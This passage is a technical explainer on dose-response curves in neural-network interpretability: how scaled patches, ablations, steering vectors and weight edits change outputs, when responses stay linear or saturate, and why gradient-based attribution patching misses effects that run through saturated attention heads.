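# Dose and response in neural networks: when scaling a patch, ablation or weight edit changes behaviour in proportion, and when the response saturates

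## What a dose is, and what it means for a response to be linear

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In an intervention, one of its basic experiments, a researcher runs the network on some text, changes the value of one internal part during the run, and measures how much the output changes. The size of the change to the internal part is the *dose*, and the change in the output is the *response*. Both words come from pharmacology, where a dose-response curve plots the effect of a drug against the amount a patient takes.

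Many conclusions in the field depend on the shape of the dose-response curve. Researchers assume the curve is a straight line when they estimate the effect of a large change from the slope at a tiny one, or when they halve the strength of an intervention in the hope of halving its side effects. The curve is sometimes straight and sometimes flattens early. To tell which, researchers first have to decide what they are increasing, in what units, and which output they are measuring.

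### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments on language models concern the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts a running total at the token's position, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

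Two kinds of component add to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It gives every earlier token a score, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one using the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The head uses these weights to average vectors computed from the tokens, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. A layer holds several heads, and Elhage and colleagues showed that their joint output is exactly the sum of their separate outputs, so a researcher can change one head without changing the others in that layer.

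The second kind, the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

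Heads and MLP layers both receive a rescaled copy of the stream. A *normalisation layer*, either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, first brings the vector to a fixed size. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes out the usual arrangement, which in simplified notation is:

x_mid = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(Norm(x_mid))

After the last layer, one more normalisation and a matrix convert the stream into *logits*, the raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This *logit difference*, or margin, is the most common measure of response in the experiments.

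A *component* is any part that a researcher can change alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space, a direction being a fixed combination of many numbers in a vector. (An activation is the value that a component takes on a given input.)

The reason to expect a linear response is that the logits are a linear projection of the summed component outputs, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) puts it. If a component in the last layer adds twice as much to the residual stream, it adds twice as much to each logit, but only if the final normalisation stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights. This is a problem for dose experiments because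 the scaling can change with the dose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still uses a similar approximation. A component in an early layer also reaches the logits mostly through later heads and neurons, none of which is a linear function of its input.

### Four interventions of adjustable size

A *patch* replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves an activation from the Louvre prompt, inserts it during the Colosseum prompt, and watches the logits for Rome and Paris. If *a* is the component's value on the first prompt and *a′* its value on the second, a patch of adjustable size sets the component to

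a + t(a′ − a)

Setting *t* = 0 changes nothing, *t* = 0.5 puts the component halfway between its values on the two prompts, and *t* = 1 is the ordinary full patch. Values of *t* above 1 push the component past its value on the second prompt.

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a random other input. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about network components, gives the partial version, which mixes the original and the replacement:

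(1 − α) × original + α × replacement

For zero ablation the second term vanishes and the component keeps the fraction 1 − α of its output.

The measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component, so zero ablation is a dose of arbitrary size. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested this method on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation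 and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. On those figures, most of the measured effect of removing a typical component by either method came from the value that replaced it.

A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the stream to push the output towards some concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as h + αv, where *h* is the stream and α the strength. Usually *v* is a difference of means, the average activation over prompts that show the concept minus the average over prompts that do not. Unlike a patch, steering applies the same vector to every prompt and has no natural full dose, so the researcher has to decide how far to increase α.

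A *weight edit* changes the network's parameters from W to W + tΔW, and so acts on every input. Some weight edits are equivalent to ablations. For example, multiplying a head's output matrix by 1 − α scales the head's output by the same factor at every position of every prompt. But when an edit changes the matrices that set a head's attention scores, equal steps in the weights can produce unequal steps in the head's output, because the scores pass through a softmax. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and single MLP neurons as its units for both activation and weight interventions, because heads and neurons both add to the same residual stream.

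### Units

Researchers state doses in at least three kinds of unit: the absolute length of the vector they add, the component's own output (as in "remove 30% of this head"), and the contrast between two prompts, which is what *t* measures in a partial patch. For one prompt and one fixed direction, the choice of unit only rescales the horizontal axis, so it doesn't affect whether the response is linear.

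The choice of dose unit matters when responses are averaged over prompts. In an invented example with two prompts, a full patch adds 1 to the logit difference on each, and each response is linear up to the full patch and flat beyond it. The component has to move by 2 to reach its partner value on the first prompt, and by 10 on the second. If dose is measured in contrasts, the average response is a straight line up to 1 and flat after that. If dose is measured in absolute length, the average rises by 0.3 per unit up to 2, then by 0.05 per unit up to 10, and then stops rising. A reader of the second curve would report early, gradual saturation, which neither prompt shows.

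Scaling and patching can also move an activation in different directions. Scaling a head's output down moves it along a line towards zero, while patching moves it along a line towards its value on another prompt. For a neuron, these lines are the same because its activation is a single number. A head's output is a vector, so the lines generally differ, and removing half of the output is a different experiment from patching it halfway.

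One way to make lengths comparable is to scale them by how much the activation varies naturally. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, multiplies a unitless strength by a robust estimate of the spread of activations along a reference direction. The estimate is the median absolute deviation times 1.4826, which equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. A strength of 2 then means about two standard deviations in any model, but a change of that size may not have the same effect in each.

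### Four properties that often go under one name

People say "linear" for several different things. Write E(t) for the measured quantity at dose *t*.

A response is *proportional* if E(t) = kt, so that half the dose gives half the effect. In the rest of the discussion, "linear response" means a proportional one. When a response is linear, a researcher can measure the slope *k* at small doses and use it to predict the effect of large ones.

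A response is *affine* if E(t) = c + kt, a straight line that need not pass through zero. When E is the change from the untouched run and dose zero is that run, E is zero at dose zero, so a response that is affine all the way down to zero is also proportional. If the zero of the scale lies somewhere else, an affine response need not be proportional. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale on which +1 is the untouched model and 0 is the midpoint between two prompts, and fits a component's contribution with a constant plus a slope times the dose. If the constant is 3 and the slope is −2, halving the dose from 1 to ½ doubles the contribution from 1 to 2, even though the response is a straight line.

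A response is *monotone* if increasing the dose never reverses the effect. A monotone curve can bend, and a curve with a clear overall trend can still fail to be monotone. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. The experimenters turned a single neuron up and down, and three AI raters scored how distant the replies sounded. Distance mostly rose up to a strength of 0.4 in either direction, with small reversals, and at 0.5 it stopped rising while the replies became vaguer.

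Effects are *additive* across components if the effect of changing A and B together equals the sum of their separate effects. Additivity doesn't depend on the shape of either component's dose-response curve. For example, if doses *s* and *t* to two components produce an effect of s + t + st, the effect is linear in each dose alone, but full doses of both (s = t = 1) produce an effect of 3, while the separate effects add up to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme cases as logic gates. If either component is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting one has no effect and corrupting both destroys the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both components, corrupting either one destroys it, and corrupting the other as well has no further effect.

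### How to test for each

The basic test for linearity is to measure the response at three or more doses, since a line can always be drawn through two points. A common summary is R², the share of the variation in the response that a fitted line accounts for. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a published rule to steering curves that requires an R² of at least 0.90, a p-value of at most 0.05, and a positive slope. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the curves for all five moral foundations passed, which the study uses to justify summarising each curve with a single slope.

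The R² of a straight-line fit is a reasonable summary of a trend but a weak test of proportionality. If the response is the square of the dose, for example, the best straight line through seven evenly spaced doses from 0 to 1 has an R² of 0.92 and passes easily. Yet the true curve starts out flat, so a slope measured near zero dose would predict no effect.

A stricter test is to fit the line on some doses and predict the response at others. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their line on three doses, froze it, and tested it on two more. Both new doses lay between the fitted ones, and they acknowledge that accurate predictions there show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. Predicting the response at a dose beyond the fitted range would be harder, and closer to the extrapolation that a gradient estimate involves.

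A third test looks for curvature directly. For a change δ to an activation, applied at dose *t*, the response near zero is

E(t) ≈ t(g·δ) + ½t²(δᵀHδ)

where *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the linear estimate. *Attribution patching*, a shortcut for screening many components at once, uses that term alone with *t* = 1 and never runs the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) accordingly expects the shortcut to miss most where the quadratic term dominates. A large quadratic term is good evidence of a bend. A small one is less reassuring, because an S-shaped curve has no quadratic term at its midpoint and still flattens at both ends.

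Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, turn the comparison with the initial slope into a single number. They add a vector J to the stream at strength ε and compute

relative nonlinearity = |measured effect − ε × initial slope| / |ε × initial slope|

A value of 0.2 means the linear prediction is off by a fifth of its own size. To test additivity, they inject two vectors separately and together, then divide the gap between the joint effect and the sum by the total size of the separate effects. They note that the joint run also uses a larger dose, because two unit vectors at right angles sum to a vector of length √2, about 1.41. A gap may therefore mean that the two vectors interact, or that the larger dose is outside the range where the response is linear.

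### The graded-response criterion

One published standard, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2*, "Graded Response", requires a curve that is not straight. The effect must be measured at seven or more intervention strengths and must rise monotonically with strength, with a threshold below which little happens and a plateau above which more dose adds nothing. The framework's *External Validity* page gives a different minimum of five strengths and adds an R² above 0.8. According to the same page, most papers in the field report a single strength, usually full ablation, so either minimum would be an improvement.

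The model for the expected shape is the Hill equation from pharmacology:

E(α) = E_max × αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ)

Here E_max is the height of the plateau, α₅₀ is the dose that gives half of it, and *n* sets the steepness. With *n* = 1 the curve starts out nearly straight, then flattens. The initial slope overpredicts the effect by 10% at a tenth of α₅₀ and by a factor of two at α₅₀. With *n* = 2 the initial slope is zero, so a negligible effect at small doses doesn't rule out a large effect at higher ones.

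The plateau requirement is meant to test specificity. If an intervention is just breaking the model, damage keeps growing with dose, whereas a particular mechanism can only be switched off or driven to its limit. This is a fair concern for steering vectors, which have no natural maximum. The requirement suits partial ablation poorly, because the dose ends at full removal and a component whose effect is proportional throughout will never show a plateau. A perfectly linear response also has no threshold, so it fails both parts of the pass condition. The criterion's reporting rule allows a researcher to state that neither a threshold nor a plateau appeared and explain why, and for a linear component that would be the correct report. Comparing the target behaviour with unrelated ones at each dose, which the framework also recommends, seems a more direct way to catch general damage.

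### The readout shapes the curve

Whether a response has a threshold also depends on what the researcher plots. Suppose an answer starts with a probability p of 0.01, and each unit of dose adds 1 to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The response is then a straight line in log-odds.

| Dose | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −3.60 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −2.60 | 0.07 |
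| 3 | −1.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.40 | 0.996 |

When the response is plotted as a probability, the same experiment shows a threshold around dose 2 and a plateau from about dose 8. Whether it passes the graded-response criterion therefore depends on which measure is plotted. The slope of the probability at dose 0 is 0.0099 per unit of dose, so a linear extrapolation to dose 10 gives 0.11, while the true value is 0.996.

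Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards personas such as psychopathy and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, consistent with log-odds that change linearly with steering strength. This held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two others, and they report that it breaks down at large strengths. However, they fitted averages over many questions, and an average would also climb smoothly if each question flipped abruptly at its own threshold and the thresholds were spread out evenly.

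With more than two possible answers, an answer's probability can rise and then fall even when its logit follows a straight line. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens to most tokens in a simplified model where steering moves every logit in an exact straight line. For example, if three tokens have logits 4, 2α and 3α − 4, the second token has a probability of 0.02 at α = 0, 0.67 at α = 3 and 0.12 at α = 6, by which point the third has overtaken it. The logit difference between the first two tokens follows a straight line throughout.

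Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The choice of measure can change which part of a prompt looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patches to the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, with a ratio for how far the last token of the subject stood out. For the same patches, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

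Heimersheim and Nanda go further, stating that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits. They offer this as practical advice from experience, without a dose sweep to support it, and they note exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the logit difference so far.

### Where a bend can come from

Between the dose and the number on the plot there are five places where a straight line can bend.

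- **Attention softmax.** Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, raising that token's score further changes almost nothing.
- **MLP nonlinearity.** A dose that carries a neuron's input across the bend in its function changes how strongly the neuron responds to the next unit.
- **Normalisation.** Each normalisation layer divides by the size of the stream, so a large enough addition shrinks everything else in the stream and, in the end, limits its own effect.
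- **Other components' reactions.** Later heads can make up part of what an ablation removes, which bends the curve if they switch on at some level of damage, but only lowers its slope if they react in proportion.
- **Output softmax.** Probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, a bend that a researcher can undo afterwards by plotting the logit difference instead.

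## Small pushes to GPT-2's residual stream

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a very small intervention should produce a nearly proportional effect. The length of that stretch matters in practice. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez measured it in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They added vectors of varying length to the residual stream and compared the change in output with the change predicted from the slope near zero. The approach comes from linear response theory in physics, which describes how a system reacts to a push so weak that doubling it doubles the reaction.

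### The Madrid experiment

The experimenters' main prompt is a list of facts about countries and capitals, one per line, ending with "The capital of Spain is". The response *y* is the logit for Madrid minus the logit for London. They add εJ to the residual stream at one layer and one token position, run all later layers as normal, and record the change in *y*.

As before, *relative nonlinearity* is the error in the effect predicted from *k*, the slope near zero, divided by the predicted effect. The additivity test applies two pushes, along J₁ and J₂, separately and together. Its result, the *superposition error*, is the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, divided by the total size of the separate effects.

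These errors measure different kinds of curvature, and a network can have either kind without the other. To second order, with H as the matrix of second derivatives, relative nonlinearity is about ε|JᵀHJ| / 2|k|, so it depends on how the slope along J changes as the dose of J rises. The gap in the additivity test is about ε²|J₁ᵀHJ₂|, so it depends on how the slope along J₁ changes as the dose of J₂ rises.

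At the site plotted, both errors stayed mostly below 0.2 over the range shown and reportedly grew outside that range. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because the slope is estimated from small doses that are also part of the test, and the error threshold defines the linear range. The plot covers only one site, with two directions and their sum.

A tougher test takes the slope from the gradient of the untouched run, as attribution patching does, and uses it to predict the measured effects of pushes at many sites, directions and doses. The pooled predictions broadly matched the measurements, but individual sweeps varied more. The examples shown include a good straight-line fit, a mixed case and a strongly nonlinear one. The linear range evidently depends on the site and direction of the push, and a good pooled fit can hide sites where that range is short.

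Very small doses can also inflate relative nonlinearity, because it divides by the predicted effect. Suppose rounding shifts the logit difference by 0.0001 and the true slope is 0.5. At a dose of 0.1 the rounding adds an error of 0.2%, but at a dose of 0.0001 it adds 200%, even if the true response is linear. The same happens at ordinary doses when a direction has almost no effect on the output. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez treat these errors as artefacts and exclude the doses closest to zero when they fit the slope.

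If the response is linear, experimenters can also reproduce a push's effect in stages. They can make a linear estimate of the change that an early push causes at a middle layer, insert that estimate into the middle layer of a fresh run, and compare the later layers with those of the original pushed run. The match was best at intermediate doses and worse at large ones. The test checks linearity only if the inserted change is a linear estimate. Inserting the actual change at every token position would reproduce the later layers exactly at any dose, because those layers take only the residual stream as input.

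### How large is a real patch?

A dose measured as the length of a vector is hard to compare with a patch, which may move the stream a long way. Another of their experiments measures the dose, ε, as a fraction of a patch. For 20 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", they set J to the difference between the two streams at the final token, so ε = 1 is the full patch. The response is the logit for the second capital minus the logit for the first.

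They ran this test on GPT-2 small after block 10, counting from zero, which leaves one block and the final normalisation before the logits. The absolute error of the gradient estimate grew with dose, but the median relative error across the pairs stayed small over the tested range. This is better evidence about patching than the Madrid sweep, because the vectors are real differences between prompts. But the site is late in the network, so the push passes through few of the operations that could make the response nonlinear.

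Proportionality is harder to judge in earlier layers. When the patch was moved through the layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium with ε fixed at 1, its effect was weak early on and rose sharply near the end. This is probably because the country's name sits one position before the final token, so a patch at the final token can do little until attention heads have moved the information there. The layer sweep used only one dose, so it can't show whether half a patch would have had half the effect.

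Results from one model family and one type of prompt are enough to show that a transformer can have a usable linear range, but not how wide that range is in a current model or on a task where the answer depends on several interacting steps. Completing a prompt with a capital city is a fairly simple task because there is a single fact to retrieve and a natural pair of answers to compare.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "linear response" in a different sense in *Structural Inference*. They study a probability distribution over network weights near those of a trained model, with lower-loss weights more probable. They shift a fraction *h* of the data towards another kind of text, such as computer code, and ask how the average of some quantity over the distribution changes. The *susceptibility* is the derivative of that average at h = 0, divided by a constant. The quantity they use is the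 rise in loss when only one component's weights vary, for example those of an attention head. They proved that the susceptibility equals minus the covariance between this quantity and the change in loss that the new data causes, so they can estimate it by sampling nearby weights. Because the dose is a share of the data and the response is measured over a population of networks, a susceptibility can't be used to predict whether doubling a push on an activation doubles its effect.

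### The same head in two contexts

Superposition error compares two pushes at one place. Researchers more often want to add up the effects of separate components, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that this can give badly wrong results. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts from the IOI task. The clean prompt repeats one of two names, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The corrupted prompt has the same wording but uses unrelated names and repeats none of them.

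They measured each head's effect in two ways. In *noising*, they ran the clean prompt, inserted the head's output from the corrupted prompt, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. In *denoising*, they ran the corrupted prompt, inserted the head's output from the clean prompt, and recorded how far the logit difference rose. If the head's contribution just added to that of the rest of the network, the fall and the rise would be equal. The fall minus the rise is the *interaction*, the part of the head's effect that depends on the rest of the network.

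| Head in GPT-2 small | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| Layer 11, head 10 | −0.85 | −0.83 | +0.02 |

Head 9 in layer 9 has nearly nine times as much effect in the corrupted run as in the clean one. Head 5 in layer 5 has a large effect in the clean run but almost none in the corrupted one, because it helps detect a repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks.

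Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that patching effects mostly add in logits holds only in part. Among heads outside the known IOI circuit, the median interaction was zero. The rule fails for many heads inside the circuit, which are the ones researchers most want to measure.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a formula for the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the difference in everything that reaches the same point in the stream by other routes. H̄ is an average of the second derivatives over the region between the runs. It is the same mixed curvature as in the superposition error, but the second push now comes from the change of prompt.

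By this formula, the interaction should shrink when the prompts are similar, because both differences get smaller. The IOI results are consistent with this. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92). With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A researcher who wants effects that add up can therefore choose more similar prompts, but may miss heads that belong to the circuit. With swapped names, noising ranked none of the four circuit heads of the same type as layer 5, head 5 among the top 26.

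For six heads, the output was also moved step by step from its clean value to its corrupted one. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the dose, meaning the distance moved. This would happen if each head's effect were linear in dose in both contexts, with a different slope in each. It doesn't prove that the effects are linear, since two curves that bend in the same way also have a straight-line difference, and an average over prompts can hide bends in individual ones. Still, it suggests that a response can be close to linear in dose while its slope depends heavily on what the other components are doing. A slope measured on one prompt would then predict the effects of larger doses well on that prompt but not on another.

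Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The 118 heads pushed the output towards the right answer while the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong one after it was ablated.

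Adding the effects of separate ablations can also underestimate their combined effect. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, ablating the second MLP layer lowered performance by 0.37 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, about a quarter more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

### Fitting a sum to thousands of ablations

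Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how far a simple sum can go when the components number in the thousands. Their main experiments used image classifiers, where a component was either a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector) or one row of a weight matrix. For each image, they ablated many random sets of components by setting their weights to zero, and recorded the logit of the correct class minus the highest wrong logit. They then fitted

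predicted margin = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N

where zᵢ is 1 if component *i* is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient wᵢ is the component's estimated contribution to the margin on that image. The fit used between 50,000 and 200,000 random ablations per image, depending on the model.

To test the fitted sum, they ablated new random sets of components and correlated the predicted margins with the true ones. For comparison, they predicted the same margins from the effects of ablating each component alone.

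| Model | Components | Share ablated in test | Correlation, fitted sum | Correlation, single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight rows | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

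Single ablations predict joint ablations far from perfectly, so the effects are not exactly additive. The fitted sum does better because its terms estimate each component's average effect in a network already missing 5% or 10% of its parts, which is also the condition of the test. Its accuracy dropped when the experimenters ablated a larger share than they had used for fitting.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for such networks, but argue that it still predicts well. However, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 56% of the variation in the margin. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were always twice the true change would score a perfect 1. Some of the unexplained variation may be due to estimation error, though, especially for ViT-B/16, where almost 83,000 coefficients were estimated from 200,000 ablations.

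Random sets are also an easy test of additivity, because they rarely contain a whole group of components that do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that on the IOI task, the effects of ablating a random set of heads were roughly additive, while ablating a set of related heads of the same size did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Even a perfect fit to such ablations would give no evidence about dose, because each component in the fitted sum is either fully present or fully absent. Suppose one component's effect grows as the square of the fraction removed, while another has no effect until 90% of it is gone. If fully ablating either one lowers the margin by one unit, both get a coefficient of 1, and the sum can be exact for every combination of full ablations. Removing half of each would lower the margin by 0.25 for the first and not at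 all for the second, whereas a linear reading of the coefficients predicts 0.5 for each.

The proof by Vaidyanathan and colleagues allows for the same possibility. The interaction is zero whenever the output has the form f(s) + g(t), where *s* is the dose to the component, *t* is the dose to everything else, and *f* and *g* can be curves of any shape. Networks built with Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers, often have outputs of this form because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the stream. This separation doesn't guarantee that half a patch produces half the effect. In 99 of 129 Tracr networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs they tested.

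## Attention keys and queries that feed a saturated softmax

Shah and colleagues needed at least 50,000 runs to fit their sum for a single image. Few researchers can do that many runs on a large language model, so many estimate the effects of patches from gradients instead. Such an estimate is right only if the slope at zero dose stays the same all the way to the full patch. Attention heads can violate this condition badly. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the slope is almost zero, even if a full patch would move that weight to other tokens.

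### One backward pass for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way to estimate every patch between two prompts at once. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save every activation again, and compute the logit difference.
3. Run one backward pass from that logit difference, which gives its gradient with respect to every activation in the corrupted run.
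4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one and take the dot product of the result with the gradient.

The dot product estimates how far the logit difference would move if the researcher patched the clean activation into the corrupted run.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting its backward pass as two, which is 30,000 times less. Single neurons are even more numerous than heads. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

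Nanda expected the estimate to fail when a patch moves a nonlinear function from a flat region to a steep one. His examples include an attention weight close to zero or one, and a neuron whose input is so negative that its output barely changes. He also expected the estimate to work poorly for large patches, such as replacing the whole residual stream, because of normalisation. A change along the stream's own direction alters only its length, which the normalisation layer resets, so the layer's gradient in that direction is zero.

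In an invented example of this error, two streams enter the final normalisation with equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and produce logit differences of 3 and −3. Replacing the second stream with the first changes the logit difference by 6, but the gradient estimate is 4.5. Treating the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda suggested, gives an estimate of exactly 6 because the streams have equal length.

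Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 small with IOI prompts. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the other layer outputs, head outputs, and the queries and keys inside heads. So the attention problem arises in some experiments and not others, depending on whether a patch moves a head into or out of the softmax's flat range.

### Why a saturated head has almost no slope

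To score the earlier tokens, a head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at every position it can attend to. A token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by a constant. If a researcher patches one key and leaves everything else in the head alone, only one score changes. Call it *s*, and let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. The token's attention weight is then

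w = eˢ / (eˢ + Z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u = s − log Z

The attention weight *w* is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the relative score *u*. Its slope is w(1 − w), which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and falls towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the relative score is 6 and the patch would take it to −6. At the start the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. The score is linear in the key, so a partial patch moves it by the same fraction as the key:

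| Dose t | Relative score | Attention weight | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.953 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.047 | −0.950 | −0.022 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.002 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

The gradient estimate misses 97% of the change. The first quarter of the dose produces about 5% of the full effect, and the middle half produces about 91%. Adding the second-order term improves the estimate for the full patch only slightly, to −0.21.

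If a patch starts in the steep part of the curve, the gradient overestimates its effect instead. At a relative score of 0 the slope is 0.25, so for a patch that raises the score by 6, the gradient estimate is a rise of 1.5 in the attention weight, which can rise by only 0.5. Nanda considered overestimates less harmful than underestimates. A researcher usually runs real patches on the components with the highest estimates, which reveals which were too high, but has no reason to check a component whose estimate is near zero.

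Patching a query changes all the head's scores, so the one-variable formula no longer applies, but the slope is still close to zero when one score is far above the rest.

The same formula gives the dose at which a token that receives little attention starts to matter. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that a small attention weight *w* becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/*w*), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 9.2 for 0.0001. A patch that raises the score by less than this leaves the weight small, so it has little effect through that weight.

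They used the threshold to help explain a puzzle about learned patches. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying only the stream's component along that direction from one run to another changes the answer. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six models of up to a billion parameters, these partial copies moved the output further than copying the whole stream did.

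To first order, copying the whole stream changes a head's score by a·Δ, where *a* is the gradient of the score and Δ is the difference between the two streams. Copying only the part along a unit direction *d* changes the score by (a·d)(d·Δ), which can be as large as ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). Suppose *a* and Δ are at right angles and the product of their lengths is 12. Copying the whole stream then leaves the score unchanged, but copying only the part along the best direction raises it by 6, enough to take an attention weight from 0.01 to about 0.8.

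Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the role of attention by holding every later attention weight at its unpatched value. This removed 58% of the excess effect of the learned directions, summed over sites, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-stream patches. Changes in attention weights therefore seem to account for little of the net effect of an ordinary residual-stream patch in these models, although effects of opposite sign could cancel in the sum. The formula described the first block after a patch well, but it was less useful for predicting where attention matters. The largest rise in attention often came in a later block, and simple predictors did as well as the formula at locating the sites where the effect ran through attention.

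### Recomputing the softmax exactly

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues measured how often attribution patching misses important components. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value (the vector that the head averages across positions) and output at each position as separate components, and compared the ranking by gradient estimate with the ranking by real patches.

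One prompt names a city, Barcelona, and asks for its country, with patches taken from a prompt about Beijing. Here, many components of Pythia-12B, especially keys and queries, had a large true effect but ranked low by estimated effect. For many of these, the real patch substantially changed an attention weight, which is consistent with saturation.

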